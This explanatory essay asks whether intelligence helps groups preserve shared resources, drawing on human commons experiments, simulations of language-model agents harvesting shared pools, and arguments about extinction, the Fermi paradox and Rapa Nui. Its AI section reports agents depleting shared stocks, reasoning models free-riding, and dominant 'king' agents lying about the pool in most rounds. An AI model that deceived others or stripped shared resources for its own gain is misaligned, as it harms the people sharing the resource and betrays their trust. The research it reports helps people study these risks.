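Punishment works by changing which choice earns a player the most. If the four players in the game imposed a fine of 12 units on anyone who took more than 5 tokens, a player would earn 7.5 from taking 5 and 6.3 from taking 10 when the others took 5. Taking 5 would also lose less than taking 10 when the others took 10, so a player who calculates well and cares about nobody else would take 5. If the players caught only half of the offenders, they would need a fine of 24 to have the same effect on average.

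Information about other users is less useful if nobody can act on it. Dubois and colleagues describe an earlier experiment where people took more when they could see what each group member had taken and earned, because they copied the most successful member, who was also the least cooperative. In their own experiment, 104 students in Montpellier played the game for 20 rounds without fines. Players took less when they could choose whether to reveal their catch than when the computer revealed everyone's. Cooperative players may have set an example by revealing their catches, while greedy ones kept theirs private. In a second version, players could also lie about their catch. Players showed similar restraint on average, but the least cooperative ones began to use the information strategically.

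*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research from several disciplines, finds support for Ostrom's conclusions and adds that people cooperate more when they identify with the group. However, most of the studies in the review were laboratory experiments. Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they show that communities can manage a shared resource but not how often they do. She also described failures, including two Turkish fisheries that had no effective limits.

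### Ability in repeated games

People who expect to meet again can restrain one another without fines. Suppose the four players agree to take 5 tokens each, and to take 10 in every later round if anyone breaks the agreement. A player who breaks it earns 18.3 once and nothing afterwards, while one who keeps it earns 7.5 in every round. Keeping the agreement therefore earns more on average as long as the chance of another round is always at least 59 per cent. Players have to compare a gain now with losses later to see this, and intelligence might help them do so.

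Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), using games that included the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. They formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. Higher intelligence greatly increased long-run cooperation, especially when players had to weigh a short-run gain against a long-run loss. Conscientiousness and agreeableness also affected cooperation, but only temporarily.

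This is good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate when it is in their own long-run interest. It does not show that more intelligent people care more about their partners, since a selfish player with enough foresight would also cooperate in such a game.

The advantage of higher intelligence can shrink when people know how their intelligence compares. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they had information about each other's intelligence. More intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower scores. If they cooperated less as a result, they gave up gains that intelligence helps people achieve.

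Lambrecht and colleagues also used the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Two villages might agree that they should close a lake for the same month, but each might want the month that suits its own boats. When the two outcomes were only slightly unequal, revealing the players' intelligence disrupted coordination because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. When the outcomes were more unequal, the more intelligent players gave way.

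### Groups with a shrinking resource

Fish stocks can change in ways that a fixed table of payoffs cannot. Baggio and colleagues had groups of four American students play a video game in which they collected tokens from a grid of 400 squares and earned two cents for each. New tokens appeared at a rate that depended on how many remained, so a group that took them all had nothing to collect for the rest of the round. The groups played six rounds of three minutes and could exchange messages before each one. After the third round, the researchers either halved or doubled the rate of regrowth without telling the players.

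The researchers measured a group's general intelligence by its average university entrance score. To measure social intelligence, they asked each player to work out what the characters in a short story were thinking and intending. They used the group's lowest score on this test because they thought one member who misread the others could spoil an agreement.

When regrowth slowed, groups that scored high on both general and social intelligence did best. They were less likely to exhaust the tokens, and the total they collected was closer to the maximum possible. Groups with high general intelligence but low social intelligence used up the tokens sooner and collected less. Groups with high social intelligence alone also harvested more heavily after the change.

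When regrowth sped up, general intelligence was enough to help groups collect more of what was available. Baggio and colleagues suggest that people do not need to renegotiate when there is more to share. But when there is less, somebody has to notice, and then the group has to agree on who will take less.

The two findings on general intelligence are compatible. Players in Proto and colleagues' experiment could settle into a pattern that kept working, whereas those in Baggio and colleagues' experiment had to replace one that had stopped working. General intelligence without social intelligence may help people find a good arrangement but not help them change it together.

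The evidence from the token game has limits. Even a group that managed the tokens as well as possible would have averaged only about $1.10 per player per round, so little money was at stake. The researchers also did not assign people to groups with different levels of intelligence, as an ideal experiment would. They allowed for how much groups talked and trusted each other and for their ethnic, religious and gender mix, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

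In further results published in 2020, Jacob Freeman, Jacopo Baggio and Thomas Coyle found that groups high in both kinds of intelligence managed the resource more effectively and consistently, whether the change was ecological or social. Hyatt reports in *Anthropologist*, an article for Freeman's university, that the team watched more than 500 students play over several years. Freeman began by asking whether a community needs "a nerd or a poet" and concluded that it needs both. In his example, ten new households start using an irrigation ditch, and the community needs someone who understands how the water flows and someone who understands what the old and new users will accept as fair.

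A group that cooperates perfectly can still take the wrong amount. *Cooperation Is Not Enough* (Schill, Wijermans and colleagues, 2016) presents a computer model based on experiments in which cooperative groups sometimes took too much and sometimes too little. The members shared the catch successfully but, like many of the people in Moxnes's experiments, lacked the ecological knowledge to judge how much the resource could support.

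### From four players to a planet

When one of four players takes 10 tokens instead of 5, the group's total rises from 20 to 25, and the others can see this and retaliate. Among 4,000 players, the same choice would raise the total by 0.025 per cent, which nobody would notice. If the others did stop cooperating in response, they would mostly hurt people who had kept the agreement. Cooperation that depends on the threat of retaliation therefore becomes harder as the number of users grows, however intelligent they are.

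Each government can monitor and fine its own companies, so fewer than 200 parties have to agree with one another. Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the benefits of diversity to address socio-environmental governance challenges*, tried to connect different scales by fitting a model to small groups, American states and whole countries. They argue that involving farmers, businesses, environmental groups and officials brings in more knowledge but also more conflicting goals. Communication and shared norms can help such a group form common goals. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than an experiment, because countries also differ in wealth, history and law.

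Policies that work in one place may fail in another. *Playing nice in the sandbox*, which reports an experiment on shared resources, recommends adapting management to the differences among users. It also recommends testing such results outside the laboratory before basing policy on them.

The games also leave out people who are harmed by overuse but cannot take part, such as those not yet born. In every experiment described here, the people who lost from overuse were players, who could talk, retaliate or stop cooperating. Suppose that all ten households in the fishing village plan to leave in seven years and cooperate perfectly. Like a company with a seven-year lease, they would do best to hold the stock steady until the last year and then catch all the fish. This plan would require trust and careful monitoring, and it would leave an empty lake to whoever came next. If intelligence helps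 people cooperate, it helps future generations only when the people cooperating care about them or happen to share their interests.

The evidence on patience has a similar gap, because the tests ask people to wait for their own money, usually for months or a few years. A person could save carefully for retirement and give no thought to anyone who will live in the next century. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the loss of 100 tonnes of fish a century from now counts for about 2 tonnes today, while at 1 per cent it counts for about 37. Perrings and Kinzig note that discounting has an ethical component. Over a century, the choice of rate is partly a decision about how much other people matter, and an intelligent agent can calculate the effects of any rate without caring about the people who bear them.

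Some communities have nevertheless made rules that protected people born much later. The villagers of Törbel may have limited their herds only to stop their neighbours from overgrazing, but later generations needed the same grass, so the rule helped them too. Fossil fuels do not align the interests of different generations in this way, because the people who burn them get the heat and power at once, while much of the resulting warming will affect people not yet born.

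## How AI agents manage a shared resource

Researchers can simulate a shared stock that regrows, let several language-model agents harvest it, and record whether it survives. These agents are AI systems built on large language models that choose actions over many steps. Researchers can then repeat the run with a more capable model, or keep the model and change a rule. In a real fishery, they cannot repeat the same ten years with a more intelligent village.

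### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of this kind, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

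The agents can safely take a total of 50 tons of fish a month, or 10 each. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents take the last fish. Two other versions of the test use the same numbers with pasture or clean river water instead of fish.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the three versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main results never did, and several emptied the resource in the first month. Larger models tended to sustain the resource better, although even GPT-4o failed in almost half of its runs.

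Agents that could talk overused the resource 21 per cent less, and they spent most of their talk negotiating. Adding a single sentence also helped. It warned each agent that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, "the shared resources will decrease next month" (quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025). Piatti and colleagues call this "universalization", after the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They concluded that most models failed because they could not work out how their catches would affect the group over time.

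The sentence supports that diagnosis, but it both prompts the agent to think morally and gives it the sustainable catch, which the agent would otherwise have to calculate. An agent that improves may have become more considerate or may simply have used that number.

Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer to established groups of GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

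### Reasoning and free-riding

If models fail because they cannot foresee the consequences, better reasoning should help. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such models in public-goods games. These games have no stock that can run out, but they pose a similar conflict between personal and shared gain.

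In a simple public-goods game, four players each have one coin to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 2 coins. If one player keeps their coin while the others contribute, that player ends up with 2.5 and the others with 1.5 each. If everyone keeps their coin, each player has 1.

In the games that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, agents could also pay to punish one another. Reasoning models avoided paying to punish and free-rode more often than other models, and both they and their groups earned less as a result. One plausible explanation is that punishing is a form of contribution, because the punisher pays for it and everybody benefits when the free-rider reforms. An agent that works out its own best move would therefore leave the punishing to others.

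Proto and colleagues found the opposite in people, whose groups cooperated more in repeated games when their members were more intelligent. The comparison between models is rough because reasoning models differ from others in their training as well as in the length of their reasoning. But it is evidence against the idea that better reasoning reliably leads to cooperation.

### Equal agents, a boss and a king

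GovSim gives every agent the same power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) changes this in a simulation called SovSim, adapted from an experiment that Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues ran with people. Four agents share a pool worth $120. Each can take up to $30 a round, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a cap of $120, so together they can take $60 a round without shrinking the pool. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

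In each round an agent earns

(amount taken ÷ 3) + (amount left in the pool ÷ 4).

An agent that takes $3 more therefore gains 1 from taking it and loses 0.75 from the shared part, for a net gain of 0.25. The other three agents lose 0.75 each, or 2.25 in all, so the group loses 2. If all four follow this reasoning and take $30 each, they empty the pool and earn 10 each. If they take $15 each, they earn 20 each and the pool recovers fully. They would earn 30 each by taking nothing, so the pool is less like an ordinary fishery than a lake that also earns money from visitors.

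Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, the agents are equal and choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but still cannot take more than $30. In the third, a "king" also moves last and may take everything that remains. In the fourth and harshest version, the king first tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

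| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

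Ten of the eleven models preserved the shared pool in every run when the agents had equal power, but only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash did when one agent was king. GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, lost the pool in every run, after fewer than four rounds on average.

GPT-4o-mini's kings took nearly everything in the first round, which was bad for them as well as for the group. A clever selfish king would have preserved the pool. If the other three agents take $12 each, $84 is left. A king who takes all of it earns 28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 earns 23 and leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. By doing this for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth, the king would earn 281 in total, about ten times as much as by taking everything at once.

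The $30 limit on the boss shows that a rule can help preserve a shared pool without changing the agent. Across the six models Borah studied most closely, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. GPT-5 took close to the limit in every round as boss, but the workers took only about $9 each, so the total stayed just under $60. The limit and the workers' restraint saved the pool, much as the rules at Törbel could protect the pasture from a greedy herdsman.

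When the six models played a king who could lie, they announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, which would encourage the others to take less. The lies shifted income towards the king, but Borah found no clear sign that they shortened the life of the pool any further.

### Knowing the arithmetic

Borah also tested whether the six models understood the game, with 50 questions on each skill. All of them were nearly perfect at calculating how the pool would regrow. They scored 92 to 96 per cent on choosing between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about the sustainable catch correctly, but its kings still emptied the pool almost immediately.

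A king's knowledge therefore did not guarantee restraint, but among equal agents, a model's score on the sustainable-catch questions correlated with the number of rounds its pool lasted (r = 0.74). With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9 per cent of the time (p = 0.091). The correlation also depends on a single model, o4-mini, which had the lowest score (82 per cent) and was the only one whose pool did not last all 12 rounds.

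In the games with a dominant agent, Borah found a correlation of −0.93 between the share of the remaining pool that this agent took and the number of rounds the pool lasted. Across all eleven models, the correlation was −0.86. Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused the collapses. However, part of this correlation is built into the game, because play ends when the dominant agent takes everything. The correlation shows who emptied the pool, but not why GPT-5 took more than GPT-4o. A model may also answer a question correctly when asked, yet not raise that question itself when it has to act.

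With only five runs per game, a model that would keep the pool just 55 per cent of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of keeping it in all five. Borah also set the models to choose their most likely wording at every step, which can make runs nearly identical. All five of Llama's runs with a king lasted exactly two rounds and earned the same amount, so they provide little more evidence than one run would. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o succeeded with a king in four runs out of five instead of all five, and GPT-4o-mini still failed every time.

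### The last round

Surviving for 12 rounds is less of an achievement than it sounds, because some agents took more at the end. GPT-4o's king typically took about $15 a round until the eleventh, and then about $75 in the twelfth. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" in the final month. The other agents in these runs gave the same reason for taking more at the end.

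Equal agents also seem to have emptied the pool in the last round. Llama's groups earned exactly $920 in every run, which is what four agents earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the last. That plan leaves nothing in the pool, yet Borah counted all five runs as survivals. Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash groups earned the same total.

These agents behaved like the company with a seven-year lease on a lake. This is good evidence that they planned ahead, but it does little to show that they cared about the resource. A game that ended at a random time, or that scored what the agents left behind, would better distinguish planning from concern.

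### Scarcity without a king

Agents with equal power can also fail when the resource cannot meet their needs. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve. The reserve regrows by the same kind of formula as the fishing village's lake, so it recovers fastest when it is half full. Each agent represents an electricity user with its own battery and a daytime energy surplus like that from solar panels. Its instructions are to keep its own supply running. It can cut its demand or contribute energy to the reserve, but it cannot talk to the others or see what they take.

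Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the speed of regrowth. Agents running on small or mid-range models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all preserved the reserve when their combined demand did not exceed the most it could regrow in a round. They all overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent above this limit. At 20 per cent, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the agents later had less energy for themselves.

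This outcome was avoidable despite the scarcity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what perfectly rational users would do if they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's. They found that a single planner would sustain the reserve, and so would four users who each cared only about their own supply. The agents behaved more like users who gave the future much less weight.

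The agents may have behaved like impatient users because they valued immediate use more than future supply, or because they misjudged how fast the reserve would regrow, as the people in Moxnes's experiments probably did with fish. The level of the reserve alone is not enough to tell which happened. A better forecast would help an agent that had miscalculated but might not help one that was impatient.

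### Agents that make their own rules

SovSim's agents know exactly what each choice will earn them. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents had to learn from experience how fishing effort affected their catches and the stock. They could see how some of the others were doing, pay to punish one another, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. They had to eat a fixed amount each round, and an agent that ran out of wealth starved. Runs lasted up to 50 rounds.

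When the fish regrew quickly, groups running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often lasted close to the full 50 rounds. They survived significantly longer than groups running on any other model; those using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's agents kept adjusting the rule as they learned, and cautiously raised the permitted effort late in the run, while GPT-4o's agents barely changed theirs. This is evidence that reasoning helps, which complicates the result from public-goods games. Working out one's best move may encourage free-riding when the payoffs are known, but reasoning is more useful when agents have to discover how a fishery works.

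The rules also affected how long groups lasted. Groups with neither voting nor information about their neighbours lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. Voting alone sometimes did better than voting combined with information about others, especially in groups whose agents began with selfish norms. Gupta and colleagues suggest that seeing who is doing well can make such groups less stable. Dubois and colleagues describe an experiment in which people likewise copied the group member who took the most.

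The survival figures do not distinguish overfishing from underfishing. Gupta and colleagues ended a run as soon as one agent starved, even if the lake was full of fish. Some groups that began with generous norms protected the stock but failed in this way because they caught too little.

### Hundreds of agents

In a group of four or five, agents can notice what one of them does. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups by asking models to write a strategy and then turn it into code. The code could play thousands of games without running the model again. Three small models wrote 9,216 strategies, half under instructions to serve the group and half to serve themselves.

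In the version with a shared resource, each player harvests either lightly or heavily. If everyone harvests lightly, half of a full stock remains, and the stock then recovers completely. One player harvesting heavily reduces the next round's stock by about 16 per cent in a group of 4, but by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant and tended to copy the type of assistant that earned more. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible total income and 100 the best, populations playing in groups of 4 ended at 91, while those playing in groups of 64 ended at 15. In the groups of 4, 56 per cent of people used group-minded assistants, compared with 19 per cent in the groups of 64.

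This is close to George Williams's argument about birds that limit their breeding, except that behavior spreads by copying instead of inheritance. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of group-minded assistants, and these groups earn so much that people copy them. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of such assistants. The resource still declines even though the model's intelligence doesn't change and each user chooses an assistant sensibly.

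Real users may be loyal to a brand or care about more than income, and the simulated assistants could not communicate or build reputations. Willis and colleagues present the result as a warning about risks rather than a forecast. The models also differed before any copying began. In groups of 64, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only about half the possible welfare even when every strategy was meant to serve the group, while the models from Anthropic and OpenAI did well.

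### Agents with false information

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, examined agents that reason from a false belief about their habitat. In a game, the agents build industry and armies, attack one another and draw on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, they all lose. The instructions lead the agents to believe that green energy restores the biosphere, although it only slows the loss.

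Even careful planning from that premise would not reveal that the stock can never grow. But when the agents were told how much of the biosphere remained, they depleted it more slowly and lied less often about whom they planned to attack. Some agents lied about this even without permission. Explicit permission to lie increased bluffs and diversions more than it increased attacks on players they had promised to leave alone.

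Letting agents see their neighbours' resources increased attacks but also preserved more of the biosphere. A study that measured only how well the agents treated one another would have missed this benefit.

### How much the games can show

These simulations are all simple. Fish in GovSim double every month, whereas those in the fishing village's lake grow by at most 40 per cent a year, so a real manager has less room for error and waits longer to discover a mistake. The simulations also treat the stock as a single number, so no agent in SovSim can wipe out a native trout while keeping the total at $120. They therefore test whether agents can sustain a yield, which is only part of good judgement about a habitat.

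The wording of the instructions may matter as much as the model. SovSim's instructions to the king give a formula for its earnings "this month" and do not tell it to maximise anything, but GPT-4o wrote in the last round that its goal was to maximise its payoff. A formula for total earnings over 12 months might have led the other kings to hold back. Borah did test whether words like "king" and "peasant" encouraged greed, by replacing them with neutral labels for two models. GPT-4o still kept the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still lost it in all five.

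Wording had a much larger effect in a test of single decisions. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, gave models a choice between an option that benefits everyone and one that does irreversible harm for a quick gain. They increased the pressure over six levels, for example by making one business figure the only measure of success. Averaged over these levels, an open Qwen model chose irreversible harm about 25 per cent of the time. This rose to 97 per cent when its instructions were to talk warmly about sustainability but let the near-term business figure decide.

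Northen and Wang also trained versions of the same model on texts about outcomes that are good for people, the living world and AI. These versions chose irreversible harm less than 9 per cent of the time, and instructing the most resistant one to talk green but act for profit raised its rate only to about 7 per cent. Their scores on a short test of general knowledge did not change. This suggests that developers can alter how a model treats living things without making it noticeably more or less capable, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. The researchers belong to Bioaligned Labs, which released the trained models, so independent replication would be valuable.

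A model may also give the expected answer because the commons problem appears in its training data. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly for this reason. Textbook knowledge could explain why so many models pass when all the agents are equal but fail when one is king, a situation that textbooks discuss less. Identifying the scenario as a game could instead lead a model to take all the fish, since nobody would be hurt.

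The harvesting results above come from models released before mid-2026, several of them small, low-priced versions. GovSim is still in use, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a study of self-government among agents. Northen and Wang's survey of 21 current models is more recent, but it covers single decisions rather than repeated harvests. The best models in it already scored so close to zero harm that the test could no longer show whether they had a lasting disposition to avoid harm or only appeared to because nobody had yet managed to make them fail. Newer models may well manage shared resources better, but GPT-5 failed where GPT-4o succeeded, which is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

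## What the record of species shows

Some writers claim that intelligence tends to destroy the species that has it. Sternberg rejected this hypothesis by defining intelligence in a way that excludes it. Humans are the only species known to have built an industrial civilisation, and they have not gone extinct. The evidence therefore has to come from reasoning about other planets, from less intelligent organisms that damaged their habitats, and from particular human societies.

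### The "lethal mutation"

The linguist Noam Chomsky helped to popularise the biologist Ernst Mayr's view of intelligence. Chomsky's *Human intelligence and the environment* (2010) retells a 1990s debate between Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan. In The Massachusetts Review, Chomsky summed up Mayr's view as "what we call intelligence may be a lethal mutation." The environmental writer Richard Heinberg's essay for Resilience, *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025), credits the idea of a lethal mutation to Mayr himself.

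In the written exchange *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), Mayr argued that searching for radio signals from other civilisations was pointless, mainly because high intelligence so rarely evolves. He estimated that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and only one has founded a civilisation. High intelligence has evolved only once, whereas eyes have evolved independently scores of times. Mayr suggested that natural selection may not favour high intelligence, since millions of species get along without it, or that such intelligence may be extremely hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy.

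Either explanation would make intelligence rare without making it dangerous. PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?* quotes Mayr, who pointed to the many species of beetle and said, "It doesn't pay to be smart." Beetles are evidence that animals can flourish without much intelligence, but not that intelligence harms the animals that have it.

Mayr came closer to the popular claim when he wrote that civilisations are inevitably short-lived. He counted at least 20 in the past 10,000 years. But a species can outlive its civilisations. The Maya abandoned many of their great cities, but millions of Maya people are alive today.

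Chomsky also cited Mayr's estimate that an average species lasts about 100,000 years, and suggested that humans, who emerged about 200,000 years ago, may have outlived their time. But a species can last much longer than the average. Mayr noted that the widespread, numerous species that fossil hunters usually find lasted for millions of years. Humans are now widespread and numerous, so by that comparison they are a young species.

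Sagan replied that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid." He expected other planets to produce some creature that could build a radio telescope, not necessarily a human, and many evolutionary paths might lead to one. He also accused Mayr of using the example of Earth selectively. Earth produced a technological species with about 5 billion years of evolution still to come, so generalising from Earth would imply that similar planets should also produce such species in time. If one planet is too small a sample for that, we cannot use Mayr's figure of one species in 50 billion to draw conclusions about other planets either.

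Sagan was right about this. Also, any species that asks how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did. Humans would therefore find one case on their own planet whether intelligence appears on every planet with life or on one in a billion.

Sagan also gave an example of intelligence protecting a species. He put the chance that an asteroid or comet would destroy civilisation in the next century at about 1 in 2,000. If that risk stayed the same, a civilisation that did nothing about it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a million years. One that could track and deflect asteroids might last much longer. Mayr objected that surviving an impact would not select for skill in electronics. But Sagan's argument required only the weaker claim that civilisations without this skill eventually disappear.

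### The silence from other planets

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi wondered why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations, a puzzle now called the Fermi paradox. Michael Hart made the puzzle harder to explain in 1975 with a calculation that Haqq-Misra and Baum quote. If a civilisation sent expeditions to the nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each colony soon sent out its own, the expeditions would cross most of the galaxy within 650,000 years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

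Intelligent species may destroy themselves before they can make contact with others. Heinberg suggests that they use up their resources and pollute their environments. For this to explain why we have not heard from any, almost every civilisation would have to destroy itself. If 10,000 civilisations arose and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying itself, ten would survive on average, and any one of them could fill the galaxy if it spread.

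In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest, more narrowly, that exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by a fixed percentage each year, may be unsustainable for any civilisation. Civilisations that grow this way would either collapse or slow down. Slower-growing ones could still exist, and even travel in space, without having reached Earth.

The arithmetic of growth supports part of this. Humanity uses about 1/9,000 as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. If that use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 460 years. Colonising space would only postpone the problem. Because ships cannot travel faster than light, the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth.

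On this account, growth rather than intelligence causes the collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that not all human populations grow exponentially. They give the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an example and add that such people are unquestionably intelligent.

The sustainability answer does not easily explain why slow civilisations have not arrived. A civilisation that spread a hundred times more slowly than Hart assumed would still cross most of the galaxy in 65 million years, less than 1 per cent of the galaxy's age. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) considers the possibility that a civilisation could grow quickly at its frontier while keeping settled regions within their limits. It also argues that the sustainability answer may be insufficient if it stops only some civilisations before they set out for other stars.

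Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that the silence makes it more likely that humans must restrain their growth to avoid collapse, but not that it proves this. The limit to growth may lie beyond a single planet, and an asteroid could destroy a civilisation however it grew. How much more likely depends on the other explanations for the silence. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the idea that fast growth always fails, which would guarantee silence. If silence had only a 50 per cent chance otherwise, hearing nothing should raise that estimate to 33 per cent. If silence was 90 per cent likely anyway, for example because life is rare, the estimate should rise only to 22 per cent.

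The silence is also uncertain evidence. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that probes a few metres long could be in the solar system unnoticed. Inference's *Planetary Intelligence* compares the search to taking a bucket of water from the sea. Finding no fish in the bucket would not show that the sea has none, though finding no viruses would be fairly good evidence that the sea has no viruses. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against civilisations that spread everywhere than against those that stay near where they began.

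### What one case can support

*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) stresses Haqq-Misra and Baum's point that assumptions about other civilisations come from a single planet. Humans show that a species can be intelligent enough to change its planet's climate and still be alive more than two centuries after industry began, but a single case cannot show how often such species survive.

The survival of humans so far is weak evidence that they are safe, because it is compatible with a high risk of self-destruction as well as a low one. If an industrial species had a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself in each century, about 18 per cent of such species would still survive two and a half centuries, and only those survivors would be able to discuss the risk.

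### Microbes and reindeer

Organisms with very little intelligence have also transformed or ruined their habitats. The largest change began about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen started to build up in the air. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it. It probably also removed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, which may have helped cause severe ice ages.

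Writers often call the rise of oxygen produced by cyanobacteria a mass extinction, but microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many kinds died. Some microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and animal guts. The cyanobacteria flourished, and the oxygen they released later made animal life and the ozone layer possible. Whether they damaged the planet therefore depends on which organisms one considers.

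The reindeer of St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea off Alaska, ruined their own food supply. The United States Coast Guard brought 29 there in 1944 as an emergency source of food, and its men left soon afterwards. The island had thick lichen and no wolves. The biologist David Klein, who described the herd in a 1968 paper, counted 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963, an average growth rate of about 32 per cent a year since 1944. By then they had eaten most of the lichen, which regrows very slowly, and nearly all of them starved in the harsh winter that followed. In 1966 Klein found 42 survivors, of which the only male was probably unable to breed, and the herd later died out.

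These reindeer stripped the island of food because their numbers grew from 29 to 6,000. The first 29 had the same minds and appetites but did little harm. This was not evolutionary suicide, which requires a harmful trait to spread. Elsewhere, predators, hunters and the ability to move to new areas can keep reindeer from exhausting their food.

These cases show that low intelligence does not protect a habitat. The scale of the damage depends on the number of organisms and how much each can do. Enormous numbers of cyanobacteria changed the air over millions of years. Humans have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half in less than three centuries, because they were intelligent enough to build machines that burn fossil fuels and let each person do far more than a body could alone.

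### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is often presented as a human version of St Matthew Island. In his 2005 book *Collapse*, Jared Diamond described how its Polynesian settlers cut down their palm forest, partly to move their giant statues. Without trees, they lost soil and the wood for seagoing canoes. In his account, before the first Europeans arrived in 1722, war and hunger had greatly reduced the population, which may once have been 15,000 or more. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite the island as an example of collapse.

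The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have challenged most of this story. They argue that people arrived only around 1200, that the population was never very large, and that the rats they brought helped destroy the forest by eating palm nuts. They blame the population's later collapse on Europeans and South Americans. Slave raiders from Peru took about 1,500 people in the 1860s, smallpox killed many others, and by 1877 just over 100 islanders remained.

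Two studies from 2024 support the challenge. Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the islanders' rock gardens, where stones protected crops from wind and kept the soil moist. The gardens covered less than one square kilometre, far less than earlier estimates. The researchers calculated that the island could have fed roughly 3,000 people, about as many as early European visitors thought lived there.

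The other study, by Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, examined DNA from 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe population crash leaves a trace in DNA because everyone born afterwards descends from the few survivors, so they are more closely related to one another. The researchers found signs of a small founding population that grew steadily until the 1860s, and no sign of a crash in the 1600s. A mild decline would be harder to detect, but the result is strong evidence against the catastrophe in the traditional story.

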